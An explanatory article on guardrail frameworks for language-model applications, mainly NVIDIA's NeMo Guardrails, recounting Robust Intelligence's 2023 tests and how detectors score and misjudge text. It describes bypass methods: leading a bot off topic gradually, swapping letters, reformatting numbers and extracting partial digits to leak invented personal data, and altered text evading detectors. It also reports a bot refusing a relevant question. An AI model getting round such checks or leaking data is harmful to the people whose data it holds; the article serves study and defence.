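# Guardrail bypass in language-model applications: how added safety checks fail and private data gets out

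## What a guardrail framework adds to a language-model application

A guardrail framework is software that developers place around a language model to check or steer its inputs, outputs and actions. Each check or rule is called a rail. A company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model usually wants it to stick to the company's business, turn away abuse and keep other people's details private, and a framework lets the company impose these rules from outside the model. An early example is NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from the chip maker NVIDIA. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes its design. In the same year, researchers at the security firm Robust Intelligence reported that they could lead it off its permitted topics and get personal data through it.

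A language model is a program that builds an answer piece by piece by computing which words are likely to come next. In an application, its input includes more than the user's question. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, comes before the question. Retrieval adds documents or records that the application has fetched, such as the staff handbook for a company chatbot. Many applications also give the model tools, which are functions such as a database look-up or an email sender that the application runs when the model's output calls them.

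All of this reaches the model as text, and the model has no strict internal separation between instructions and data. Prompt injection exploits this with input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. The attacker may type the input directly into the chat or plant it in an email or web page that the model later reads. The second method is called indirect prompt injection, and the person using the application may have done nothing wrong. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. Rebedea and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably, but the distinction is useful because a chatbot that recites a customer's address to a stranger may have broken only its developer's rules, and the model's general training may contain nothing against it.

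### One question through five rails

NeMo Guardrails sits between the application and the model and handles every message between them. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* divides the framework's rails into five types: input, dialog, retrieval, execution and output. Suppose a developer has set up all five types for a company's personnel chatbot. An employee gives the chatbot her email address and asks how many days of leave she has left and whether she can carry them into next year.

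The input rails receive her message before it reaches the model that will answer it. Each rail can pass the message on, alter it or reject it, and a rejection stops all further processing. Here, one rail uses a model to check whether the message looks like a jailbreak attempt, and the message passes. Another replaces the email address with a placeholder, so the answering model doesn't receive the address.

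The dialog rails use a short label for her question, something like "ask about leave balance", rather than her exact wording, to determine the next step. The developer has written a rule for this label that calls for a look-up in the personnel database. If she had asked for a stock tip, a different rule could have returned a fixed refusal without the model composing a reply.

The look-up is what NVIDIA calls an action, a function in the application's own code, so execution rails apply to its input and output. A developer might write one rail that compares the employee number in the request with that of the person logged in, and another that removes the salary field from the returned record. The remaining figure, eleven days, goes back to the framework, which selects answering the question as the next step.

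Before the model writes that answer, the framework searches the handbook for relevant passages and sends the results to the retrieval rails, which can drop or alter a passage. For example, if the search returns part of a misfiled grievance letter, a masking rail would replace the name of the colleague in it. Retrieved passages could also carry an indirect prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in a document. The table of uses in NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists jailbreak protection only under input rails, so the hidden instruction could reach the model without being checked unless the developer adds a check for retrieved text.

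The output rails run last. They receive the finished answer and can let it through, edit it or block it. In this case, one rail checks whether the handbook passages support the answer, and another looks for personal data. The employee then reads that she has eleven days and may carry over five.

Two NVIDIA documents give the middle stages in different orders. The *Architecture Overview* lists retrieval second, ahead of the dialog rails. In the *Colang Architecture Guide*'s event trace for one sample question, the framework labels the message and chooses the next step, then searches for passages immediately before the model writes. The example above follows that trace.

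An application does not have to use all five types of rail. NVIDIA says input and output rails are the most common, and the toolkit now includes a second engine built for them. According to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*, the full engine, LLMRails, runs every type of rail. The second engine, IORails, runs input, output and tool rails with less delay but does not support dialog, retrieval or execution rails. The recommended entry point uses IORails when a configuration needs only what that engine supports and otherwise uses LLMRails, so two products that both "use NeMo Guardrails" may share very little of the underlying software.

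Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. On either engine, the output rails check only the final answer. One IORails setting returns the reasoning and the answer to the application in a single string. An application that shows the whole string to the user would show reasoning that no output rail had checked.

The types of rails have also changed since 2023, which can confuse anyone who reads the original paper beside the current documentation. Rebedea and colleagues divided rails into two types, topical and execution. Topical rails guided the conversation, as dialog rails do today. Execution rails covered anything that called custom code, including the checks for harmful input and output that NVIDIA now counts as input and output rails. NVIDIA now uses "execution" only for checks on actions.

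### How a dialog rail works

Dialog rails set the original toolkit apart from a plain filter. Developers write them in Colang, a small language that Rebedea and colleagues designed as a mixture of English and Python. NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts* uses a greeting as its example. The developer first defines an intent (NVIDIA's term is "canonical form") called "express greeting" and gives a few example utterances, such as "Hello", "Hi" and "Wassup?". The developer then writes a flow, a short script that sets the order of the conversation. The tutorial's flow has three lines: the user expresses a greeting, the bot expresses a greeting, and the bot asks how the user is. The developer can supply the exact words for the bot's lines or leave them to the model.

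When a message arrives, the framework first identifies its intent. It turns the message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same for all the example utterances, and picks the five closest examples. It puts these into a prompt with general instructions, a sample conversation and the current conversation, and the model completes the prompt by writing an intent for the new message. The examples only guide the model, so it can write an intent that the developer never defined, whereas older dialogue systems sort each message into one of a closed set of intents.

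The framework then looks for a flow that matches the intent. If it finds one, the flow determines the next step without input from the model. If it finds none, the framework puts the five most similar flows in another prompt and has the model predict the next step. Rebedea and colleagues describe a travel service whose developer has written a flow for booking bus tickets. If a customer asks for a flight, the model is supposed to produce something similar to the bus flow. In the last stage, the framework uses a prepared reply word for word if there is one, and otherwise the model writes the reply.

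The amount of control varies from message to message. In NVIDIA's tutorial, the greeting "Hello!" takes one call to the model, to identify the intent; the flow and the prepared text determine the reply. "What is the capital of France?" matches no flow and has no prepared reply, so it takes three calls, and the model supplies the intent, the next step and the answer. Flows therefore don't confine the whole conversation. When a message matches no flow, the model improvises what happens next, and a message can go unmatched simply because the model gave it the wrong intent.

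How often that happens depends on the examples and on the model. Rebedea and colleagues tested the matching on 231 banking questions covering 77 intents. The OpenAI model text-davinci-003 wrote exactly the right intent for 77 per cent of them when the framework could search all the available examples, and for 50 per cent when it had one example per intent. With gpt-3.5-turbo, a newer model, the figure was only 38 per cent, because that model tended to phrase intents in its own way. It rose to 73 per cent once the framework accepted an intent close in meaning to the defined one. Both models are long out of date, so the figures are no guide to accuracy today, but they show that replacing the model without changing the Colang files can change which rules take effect. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, ties the toolkit's effectiveness closely to how well it finds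 the nearest examples.

The current version offers two shortcuts. A developer can find the intent by taking the closest example instead of calling the model, or can ask the model for the intent, next step and reply in a single call. The single call saves time, but NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* warns that quality may suffer. The saving matters because the original three-stage process took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as asking the model directly.

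### Rails that run code and rails that ask a model

A rail of any of the five types reaches its decision either by running fixed code or by asking a model to judge the text. Fixed code might be a list of banned words, a pattern that matches card numbers, or a comparison of two employee numbers. LangChain's *Guardrails*, the documentation of a widely used library for building language-model applications, calls the two kinds deterministic and model-based guardrails. It describes deterministic guardrails as fast, cheap and predictable but able to miss subtle problems, while model-based ones can catch what rules miss but are slower and more expensive.

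LangChain's sample keyword filter shows how literally code applies a rule. It converts a message to lower case and blocks it if it contains "hack", "exploit" or "malware" anywhere, so it would refuse an invitation to a hackathon but allow a harmful request that avoided those words. It also checks only the first message of the conversation. The sample is meant for teaching and isn't suitable for deployment unchanged, but anyone can read its few lines and work out exactly what they will do.

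Some rails ask a language model to decide what to block. In the simplest kind, which NVIDIA calls self-checking, the framework inserts the user's message into a prompt and asks a model to answer yes or no on whether to block it. The longer of NVIDIA's two sample prompts lists ten grounds for blocking, including requests for personal information and requests to reveal the system prompt. NVIDIA cautions that the result depends strongly on how well the model follows the prompt's instructions. Instead of a general-purpose model, the developer can use a guard model, which is a language model trained for this judgement, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3 or Google's ShieldGemma.

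Some rails combine a language model with fixed code. One of the jailbreak checks in NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* computes a score from perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, and compares that score with a fixed threshold. Every rail that queries a model also needs code to turn the reply into a decision. For guard models, NeMo Guardrails does this by searching the reply for words such as "safe", "unsafe", "yes" and "no".

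This last piece of code can also fail, and it matters whether it then blocks the message or lets it through. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0 record that the software now reports an error in reading a guard model's reply, which it had previously treated as a successful check. The same version fixed a service that returned a pass when the rails a developer had requested could not run on the message at all. In both cases, the application's guardrail would have appeared to be working.

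### Where other frameworks place their checks

Other frameworks differ from NeMo Guardrails mainly in where they let a developer attach a check. LangChain designs its guardrails for agents, applications in which the model works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until the task is done. A developer can run a check once before the loop starts, once after it ends, or around each call to the model or to a tool. One built-in check pauses the agent until a person approves a sensitive action, such as sending an email or deleting records. Another detects personal data, but by default it examines only what the user types, so it would miss a customer's address that a tool retrieves from a database. The developer has to turn it on separately for tool results and for the model's answers.

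OpenAI's *Guardrails* replaces the code that sends an application's requests to OpenAI's models, so checks run on every request without further programming. It has up to three stages. Preflight checks run before the model call, input checks run during it, and output checks run on the model's response. Running input checks during the call shortens the user's wait, and the application can discard the answer if a check fails, but by then the model has already received the message. A check meant to keep personal data from the model therefore has to run in preflight, where OpenAI puts masking. NVIDIA's IORails engine can also run input checks alongside the model, but it disables this option automatically whenever an input check rewrites text, for the same reason.

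Guardrails AI is a separate framework that can also check both input and output. According to *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models*, developers can add classifier models to it, for example to detect toxic language in either. The survey also lists content-checking services from large cloud providers, including Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and Google's guardrails for generative AI. A framework can use such services too. NeMo Guardrails can call an outside service from within a rail, so that the framework determines when to call the service and how to act on the result, while the service evaluates the content.

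Companies that sell platforms for running models have also built in checks. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes the toolkit as a service that can be used in two ways. One generates an answer, with rails applied before and after the model runs. The other only checks text, so a developer can use it to screen a retrieved document or a tool's result before passing it to the model. Cloudera's *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence* includes a specific check on new tool results, intended to neutralise indirect prompt injection, which runs before the check on the user's request. After the model has run, separate checks cover personal data, any tool call the model has requested, and answers in ordinary language.

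The difference between these designs is largest for agents. An agent may call its model a dozen times for one request and read outside content each time, but checks placed only at the start and end of the job cover just the first input and the final output. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware*, which puts NeMo's rails inside a LangChain agent, therefore runs them before and after every model call.

### Why developers add rails

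A developer could try to get the same behaviour from the model itself, through rules that training has put into it. Rebedea and colleagues call these "embedded" rails, and their first argument for adding programmable ones is that embedded rails are hard to change. The usual training methods need a large collection of human-rated responses for each rule, and an application's developer cannot easily change the result afterwards. A rail in a framework is a few lines in a configuration file. If a bank decides that its chatbot should stop discussing mortgage rates, somebody can write and test the flow the same day, and can still read the rule a year later.

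A general model also would not have the bank's rule. Its maker trains it to refuse things that are objectionable nearly everywhere, but each business has to decide for itself which topics belong in its chatbot, which employees may see which records, and how to answer a customer who asks about a competitor. Retraining a model for each business would make little sense.

The developer can also keep the rails and change the model. NeMo Guardrails connects directly to any service that uses OpenAI's request format. It connects to others, including Anthropic's and Cohere's, through LangChain, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.22.0. But the rails may perform differently with a new model, because dialog rails and self-checks both rely on a model's answers, as the banking test showed. A developer who changes the model therefore needs to test the rails again.

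Rebedea and colleagues did not present programmable rails as a replacement for training. They advise developers to avoid using their toolkit as a stand-alone solution where possible, especially for safety. They describe the included sample rails as examples for developers to strengthen and adapt.

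## The 2023 test of NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails

NVIDIA released the first alpha of NeMo Guardrails, version 0.1.0, on 25 April 2023. The San Francisco firm Robust Intelligence tested that version and published the results in two posts. The first, *NeMo Guardrails Early Look* (2023), appeared on 31 May and describes how the testers led a bot off topic. In the second, the firm reported that another bot had invented a product and a third had given out personal data.

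NVIDIA had sent mixed messages about how finished the toolkit was. In its launch announcement, *Right on Track*, the company told businesses that the software included all the code, examples and documentation they needed to add safety to applications that generate text. But in the notes that came with the code, the developers presented the examples as demonstrations of how to build rails, not as ready-made safety features, and strongly recommended customising and strengthening them before using them with real customers. News coverage such as AIwire's *Nvidia's AI Safety Tool Protects Against Bot Hallucinations* (2023) presented the toolkit as protection. The testers contrasted such coverage with NVIDIA's "careful disclaimers", but they also thought that some of the problems they found were more fundamental than unfinished example rails.

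Robust Intelligence also had a commercial interest in the findings. It made a competing product, AI Firewall, and both posts end by inviting readers to request a demonstration. The firm shared its findings with NVIDIA and described its methods openly enough for readers to see their weaknesses. But it published no results for AI Firewall on the same tasks, so the posts are not evidence that its own product would have done better.

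Each of the three experiments tested less of NVIDIA's own work than the one before. The testers first ran one of NVIDIA's example bots as supplied, then adapted two of NVIDIA's examples to their own data, and finally wrote a rail that NVIDIA did not offer.

### The jobs-report bot

The first bot came from NVIDIA's topical-rails example. In *Examples*, NVIDIA recommended it to beginners and said it was meant to keep a bot on a specified topic. The bot ran on OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and used a US Bureau of Labor Statistics jobs report from April 2023 as its knowledge base. It was supposed to answer questions about the report and politely decline everything else.

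Simple off-topic questions generally did not work, according to Robust Intelligence, but the testers could lead the bot away from its subject gradually. Health care was an especially good starting point, presumably because the report mentions the sector several times. Once the bot had left its subject, the testers could move it further away, and it eventually answered questions about the story of the *Back to the Future* films, the Franco-Prussian War, Quebec's health ministry and the former US president George W. Bush.

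The firm called the result "unfettered access" to the model, which overstates what it found. The testers acknowledged in the same post that the bot, once off topic, would answer only factual questions. They reported no dangerous or private content from this experiment. A company running such a bot would have paid for answers to questions unrelated to its business, and some of those answers might have embarrassed it.

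The testers did not trace the drift to a cause, but the toolkit's design suggests one. Dialog rails depend on the intent that the model assigns to each message, and the prompt for assigning it includes the current conversation. A question about a health ministry resembles one about health care jobs, and after a few such exchanges the conversation contains examples of the bot answering them. The example bot therefore relied on the model to recognise when a conversation had changed subject, which may not be possible to pinpoint when the change is gradual.

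Drift was one of six findings that the firm sent to NVIDIA. Another was that the bot could behave very differently after each restart. The testers could not tell whether this variation came from the rails, the model or both. The variation is a serious problem for developers because a bot's test results may no longer hold after a restart. NVIDIA had said in its technical launch post that the toolkit could make applications "more deterministic and reliable".

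The rails also seemed to change within a single conversation. By the end of one chat, the bot responded to a relevant question about the jobs report with a stock "I don't know". This was the opposite error from the drift, since the bot refused a question it was meant to answer.

The other three findings are harder to interpret. The bot had trouble with quoted text and with messages that mixed relevant and irrelevant material. It once asked itself a question and answered it. It also kept following an old instruction about which letter to avoid after the testers had given it a new one about a word. The testers considered this unusual, but a model that has the earlier conversation in its prompt will often keep following an old instruction, and many users would want it to.

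The firm called this a brief analysis and did not report the number of sessions, attempts or successes, so readers cannot calculate a miss rate from it. The analysis shows that the example bot could drift and that people trying to make it drift found this fairly easy.

### A phone plan that did not exist

In the second experiment, the testers invented a phone company, ZZYZX, with 50 plans, and tried to build a bot that would recommend plans accurately. A customer asking ordinary questions could have run into the same failure without any attack.

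The testers first put the plans into the topical-rails example as a formatted table. None of the plan details in the bot's answers came from that table. Robust Intelligence said this was because language models read tables poorly, so the testers rewrote the plans as sentences. They then combined the sentences with NVIDIA's fact-checking example, which was supposed to check the bot's answers against the knowledge base.

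As Rebedea and colleagues describe it, the fact-checking rail prompts a model for a yes-or-no reply on whether the evidence supports the bot's finished answer. That one reply has to cover everything in the answer, which for a phone plan might mean its number, data allowance and price.

The bot handled the first three questions almost perfectly, although in one reply it offered 30 gigabytes a month and then described a plan that contradicted this. In the fourth exchange it recommended "plan 55", with 30 gigabytes a month at a price of 69.99. None of the 50 plans included that much data or cost that much, but the fact-checking rail passed the answer.

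NVIDIA's team told the testers that the failure came from the model's difficulty in verifying many facts in a single query. NVIDIA's later measurements suggest that the rail also made mistakes on easier material than a 50-plan catalogue. Rebedea and colleagues tested it on questions from MS MARCO, a public question-answering dataset, each with a passage of evidence. Half the answers were supported by their passages. For the other half, text-davinci-003 had rewritten a correct answer into a similar-looking one that the passage did not support. The rail classified 80 per cent of the answers correctly, compared with about 50 per cent expected from guessing.

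NVIDIA had another rail for catching invented facts, designed for questions without retrieved documents. This hallucination rail has the model answer the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree, because invented details tend to vary. On 20 questions with false premises, it intercepted 70 per cent of those that text-davinci-003 failed to deflect. Robust Intelligence did not report testing this rail on the phone plans. It would have caught plan 55 only if the model's answers had varied.

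Ordinary code could have checked the plan number more reliably. A rail written in Python, which NeMo Guardrails already supported, could have extracted the number from the answer, looked it up in the company's list, and rejected plan 55 every time. The experiment is good evidence against using a language model to check a catalogue, but weaker evidence about what a framework can do when developers use fixed code to check such facts.

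### Three checks on an employee number

For the third experiment, the testers gave a bot a table of invented employees. One column contained nine-digit stand-ins for US social security numbers, which they labelled "IIP" to avoid triggering any mechanism in the bot that might forbid personal data. This let them focus on the added rail, but the experiment therefore cannot show how the model would have treated a column openly labelled as social security numbers.

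NVIDIA supplied no rail for detecting personal data at the time, so the testers wrote one. They said they were new to the product and their rail might not be the best that could be built with it. They wrote three versions, revising the rail each time the previous version failed. All three checked the bot's answer before the user saw it.

The original version of the rail searched the answer for "IIP". This stopped simple requests, because an answer that gave the number would normally name the column too. The testers then asked for an answer with some of its characters rewritten, so the label no longer matched and the rail missed the data. The toolkit's fact check also ran on this answer, but it was unlikely to help because it checks whether the evidence supports an answer, and the evidence does support an accurate leak.

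The testers next added a regular expression, a piece of code that finds text of a given shape, to look for nine-digit numbers in the IIP format. This check did not depend on whether the answer named the column. But it matched only numbers written whole and in their usual format, and the testers bypassed it by getting the bot to present the number differently.

The number returned this time was inaccurate. Three of its digits belonged to a different employee, and the other six contained a mistake. Robust Intelligence thought further queries might correct the errors. The result is clear evidence that the pattern could miss altered data, but weak evidence that an attacker would have obtained a usable number.

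The last version of the check copied the approach of NVIDIA's fact-checking rail by asking a language model whether the bot's answer contained any information about employees' IIP numbers. A model can consider meaning as well as spelling, so this check should have coped better with unusual wording. The testers got past it by obtaining only part of a number, the correct last four digits of one employee's IIP.

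Four digits on their own could be a year or a telephone extension. A checker may need access to the secret itself, or at least to the user's request, to recognise them as part of the secret. The testers admitted that their question to the model might have been poorly written. A better one might well have caught this fragment, but it would still have had to deal with smaller ones.

All three versions had the same weakness. The rail checked the form of the answer, which the person asking could choose. The testers compared their efforts to a cat-and-mouse game and argued that a patient attacker could steal data by sending many small questions in parallel from many accounts. They did not test this.

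They also predicted that better models would favour the attacker. In their tests, the bot made more mistakes as the questions grew more complicated, and a more capable model would follow complicated instructions more faithfully. This is plausible, but a more capable model could also do the checking, and it should be better at recognising altered data. In their posts, they don't discuss which effect would be larger.

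Robust Intelligence considered the whole design a mistake. It advised developers to remove personal data before a bot can read it, or to keep the bot away from the data altogether, and noted that NVIDIA's developers also discouraged using rails to protect such data. NVIDIA's current documentation takes the same position. Its *Security Guidelines for LLM Integrations* tell developers to think of the model as a web browser under the user's complete control, and its *Runtime Security FAQ* advises them to enforce authorisation in the application or service that owns the protected data. The experiment therefore tested a design that both companies advised against, with a rail that NVIDIA had not written.

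### The testers' three criteria

Both posts end with the same three requirements for a satisfactory guardrail or firewall. The first is "deterministic correctness", which means the guardrail should respond to the same prompt correctly and consistently over time. The jobs-report bot failed this requirement when its behaviour changed after a restart.

The second requirement is "proper use of memory". A user should not be able to get around the guardrail by exploiting what the application remembers of a conversation, and the guardrail should detect when a user drifts off topic over several messages. A rail that evaluates each message separately would have difficulty meeting this requirement, even if it were accurate on single messages.

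Robust Intelligence called the third property "intent idempotency", meaning that the guardrail should work equally well when someone rewrites a prompt or an answer without changing its meaning. For example, a filter for toxic language should still respond even if someone replaces every S with a dollar sign. "Invariance" would have been a more usual name, since in mathematics an idempotent operation gives the same result when repeated.

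Meeting one requirement may make another harder to meet. The search for "IIP" was completely consistent, but a small change of spelling defeated it. Using a model for the check makes it less sensitive to spelling but may make its results less consistent. The testers set no thresholds for any of the three requirements and did not say how many harmless messages a guardrail could reasonably block to meet them. The requirements are useful as a list of things to test, but they don't provide a way to score one product against another.

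### How the story changed in the press

The Financial Times brought the tests to a wider audience in *Nvidia’s AI software tricked into leaking data* (2023). It reported that the researchers told NVIDIA's system to swap the letter I for J, which caused it to release personally identifiable information from a database. By 9 June, readers were discussing the story on Slashdot, a technology news forum, under the post *Nvidia's AI Software Tricked Into Leaking Data* (2023).

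The letter swap would have worked against the original version of the testers' rail, which searched for "IIP", because an answer with every I changed to J would no longer contain that string. Robust Intelligence described the successful request as a character rewrite but didn't give the letters in its text, so the two are probably the same test. If so, the swap got past a single-word search that the testers had written themselves and later improved twice, though a reader of the newspaper could easily have concluded that it got past a privacy feature built by NVIDIA.

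The story's use of the word "database" was fair, since the testers used it too. But the story left out that the employees were invented, though a careful reader might have taken a hint from its mention that the analysts used their own data sets. The tests exposed no real person's information.

The coverage also changed the product's name. The posts are about NeMo Guardrails, but the Financial Times called it the "NeMo Framework" and described it as a system that lets developers work with a range of language models. The Decoder's *Researchers claim they hacked Nvidia's NeMo framework* repeated that name. In *AI Software Manipulated into Leaking Sensitive Data*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit called it the "NVIDIA AI Platform", which could refer to much of what NVIDIA offers.

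The newspaper also reported details that were not in the posts, including that the analysts had needed only hours to overcome the restrictions and that Robust Intelligence had advised its clients to avoid the product. The firm was milder in its posts, where it called the toolkit an impressive effort moving in the right direction but recommended that companies not rely on it to protect applications in production. The newspaper quoted Yaron Singer, the firm's chief executive and a Harvard computer scientist, as saying that the problem was hard and required deep expertise.

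### NVIDIA's reply and the later versions

Jonathan Cohen, NVIDIA's vice-president of applied research and a co-author of the 2023 paper on the toolkit, told the Financial Times that the software was a "starting point" for building chatbots. He said NVIDIA had released it as open source so that others could explore it and contribute improvements, and that Robust Intelligence had identified further steps that a production application would need. He also said NVIDIA had received no other reports of misbehaviour, but this is hard to weigh because he would not say how many businesses used the software.

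After the newspaper asked for comment, NVIDIA told Robust Intelligence that it had fixed one of the root causes. Neither company said publicly which one. The most likely candidate is a change listed in NVIDIA's log for version 0.2.0, dated 31 May 2023, the same day as the first post. That version set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, to 0 when the framework prompts a model for an intent, a next step or a fact check. At that setting, the model almost always chooses the most probable continuation.

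Before this change, the rails could by chance assign the same message different intents in different sessions, and so apply different rules. That would account for some of the inconsistency the testers saw, though perhaps not all of it. Version 0.2.0 also fixed a bug in flows that run over several turns of conversation, and that bug may also have contributed.

Later versions addressed other weaknesses that the tests exposed, although NVIDIA did not attribute the changes to Robust Intelligence. The table lists the changes most relevant to the experiments.

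| Version | Date | Change | Related problem in the 2023 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2.0 | 31 May 2023 | Temperature 0 for intents, next steps and fact checks | Behaviour that differed between sessions |
| 0.3.0 | 30 June 2023 | Tools for measuring how well rails work, with initial results | Rails released without published measurements |
| 0.5.0 | 4 September 2023 | An example that uses a knowledge base in table form | Answers that ignored the table of phone plans |
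| 0.6.0 | 13 December 2023 | Fact-checking with AlignScore, a model made for the task | The invented phone plan |
| 0.6.0 | 13 December 2023 | Detection of sensitive data with Presidio, an open-source tool | No supplied rail for personal data |
| 0.8.3 | 18 April 2024 | A fix to the temperature setting in self-check and hallucination rails | Inconsistent decisions by model-based checks |

The measuring tools in NVIDIA's *Release v0.3.0* let developers test individual stages of the dialog process, as well as the moderation and fact-checking rails. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, version 0.4.0 added an experimental feature for red-teaming, which means organised attempts to break a bot. Version 0.7.0 added support for the guard model Llama Guard, and version 0.8.0 added checks for common signs of a jailbreak. By then, developers had considerably more ready-made features than the testers had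 found in May 2023.

Version 0.6.0 made the largest difference to anyone repeating the employee experiment. According to NVIDIA's *Release v0.6.0*, developers could now define input, output and retrieval rails explicitly. A retrieval rail can mask an employee's number before the model reads it, so the model has no number to disguise. Presidio can also check finished answers, but there it has the same difficulty as the testers' own rail, because the user may have changed the form of the data it must recognise.

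Setting the temperature to 0 makes a model's decisions more repeatable, but a model that gives a message the wrong intent will tend to give it the same wrong intent again. OpenAI's reasoning models, including o1, o3 and most of the GPT-5 series, accept only a temperature of 1, so developers who use them to run rails can't lower it to make decisions more repeatable. In December, NVIDIA (2025) prepared a code change that leaves the temperature setting out of requests to these models, because requests that included it failed.

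To address gradual drift, NVIDIA later offered a model trained specifically to keep conversations on topic. NVIDIA describes its input as a set of topic rules and the whole conversation, ending with the message to be judged. In *Topic Control*, the rail then receives a simple decision on whether the user's message is on topic. This is closer to what the testers meant by proper use of memory, since the model compares each message with written rules and does not need to match it to an intent first.

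A direct comparison with 2023 would be difficult. Version 0.6.0 merged the original examples into a single new sample bot and removed the old ones. A week later, version 0.6.1 replaced text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had deprecated, throughout the configurations and examples. NVIDIA still warns developers, in its *Guardrails Library*, to treat its example self-check prompts only as a starting point and to evaluate and customise them further before production use.

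## How detectors judge text, and why they misjudge it

The word search, the number pattern and the yes-or-no question in the 2023 employee test were all detectors, which are programs or models that label text as acceptable or not. Most detectors give a text a score and compare it with a threshold, a chosen cut-off. If the score reaches the threshold, the rail blocks the text. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate (the share of harmful items that the detector passes) but raises the false positive rate (the share of harmless items that it blocks). Detectors differ in what they read and how they calculate the score.

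### Word and pattern lists

A list-based detector searches text for words or patterns that a developer has written down. Its score is the number of matches, and the threshold is usually one. Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) begins with a rail of this kind, which compares each user message with a single pattern as a first defence against prompt injection. Red Hat also uses patterns to find credentials such as passwords and API keys. The search runs inside the guardrail service without calling a model. Patterns work better for credentials, many of which have a fixed format, than for attacks, which can use almost any wording.

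NeMo Guardrails' perplexity checks use formulas instead of the list, on the basis that jailbreak attempts tend to have high perplexity. One of the two formulas in NVIDIA's *Jailbreak protection* relates a message's length to its perplexity, and the sample configuration sets its threshold at 89.79. That number has no meaning outside the formula, so a developer can judge it only by testing it on real messages.

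### Classifiers over embeddings

Dialog rails compare messages with examples using lists of numbers called embeddings. NVIDIA's *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect* also uses embeddings. A separate embedding model converts each message into 768 numbers, and the detector, a random forest, classifies the message from those numbers alone. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to individual numbers and then casts a vote. Together, the votes give a probability that the message is a jailbreak. At the usual threshold, the detector reports a jailbreak if that probability is at least 50 per cent.

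Training software derives the tests from labelled examples. NVIDIA combined three public datasets, with about 8,200 entries before deduplication, and added attacks with garak, a tool for testing language models. It reports a miss rate of 4.35 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.42 per cent on JailbreakHub, a separate collection. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (2024), the paper behind the detector, says retraining takes little compute because the embedding model stays fixed and only the small forest changes. It also cautions that only use in production can show how well the detector performs over time.

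A fixed-size summary of a text has to leave things out. A one-line question and a long letter both become 768 numbers, so one hostile sentence in the letter may barely change its numbers.

### Small fine-tuned encoders

An encoder is a language model that produces a representation of a text instead of continuing it. Developers fine-tune it, training it further on labelled examples, until its last layer gives a useful score for each label. Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* is an encoder with 86 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Software first splits the message into tokens (words or pieces of words). The encoder processes each token in the context of the others and produces one number for "benign" and one for "malicious", which a standard formula converts into probabilities. In Meta's *Prompt Guard* guide, a harmless greeting scores 0.001 and an openly hostile instruction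 scores 1.000.

Meta's sample code picks the label with the higher score, which amounts to a threshold of one half. To compare versions of Prompt Guard, Meta instead set each one's threshold so that it would block 1 per cent of harmless prompts. The first version then caught 21.2 per cent of attacks and its successor 97.5 per cent. Their scores on AUC, which covers all thresholds and has a maximum of 1, were much closer, at 0.987 and 0.998. A detector with a high AUC can therefore still miss most attacks at the threshold a business needs. Meta ran this test on a private benchmark, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

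Prompt Guard 2's "malicious" label is also narrower than it sounds. It is meant to apply only to prompts that explicitly try to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful. The first version had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow unintended instructions, but Meta dropped it because it was too broad to be useful. Prompt Guard 2 may therefore label an indirect prompt injection as benign if it reads like an ordinary request.

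### Guard models with a written policy

A guard model receives its rules as text. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a prompt with four parts: a policy with numbered categories of unsafe content, an instruction to judge either the user's or the assistant's messages, the conversation itself, and the required format of the answer. The guard model writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the violated categories on the next line. Before it writes the first word, it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the probability of "unsafe" serves as the score. A developer can accept the word as written, or can use the probability and lower the threshold for blocking to make the guard stricter.

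A developer can change the policy without retraining the guard if the guard applies the policy it is given. To train Llama Guard to do this, Inan and colleagues removed categories from some training prompts. When they removed every category that an example violated, they relabelled the example "safe". They then tested Llama Guard on a dataset that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy, measuring performance across thresholds on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.837 with its original categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 when the prompt also included a few examples for each category. Changing the policy text made only a small difference, perhaps because the two policies overlap or because the guard relied mostly on its training.

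Some newer guard models write out their reasoning about the policy before they give a label. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested two of them with several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the labels for all the policies were right. The larger model scored 46.3 per cent and the smaller one 43.6 per cent, slightly above gpt-5-thinking, a general-purpose OpenAI model, at 43.2 per cent. But OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* therefore recommends the models for subjects too nuanced for small classifiers, for developers with too few examples to train one, and when speed matters less than quality and explanation.

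Reasoning takes time and computing power, so for its internal version, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select the content that needs a closer look. It also sometimes lets the reasoning model finish its check in the background. This saves money, but if a small classifier misses something, the reasoning model may never receive the text and so cannot correct the error.

### Text that the detector reads differently or not at all

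A separate detector and the main model can interpret the same message differently because they may split it into different tokens and have learned from different data. The main model is usually much larger, so it may understand spellings, styles or languages that the detector does not. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) found that altered text often evaded six detectors. For one family of alterations, average evasion rates for prompt injection ranged from 20 to 88 per cent, depending on the product. Detectors that use the main model's internal signals avoid part of this mismatch but need access to that model.

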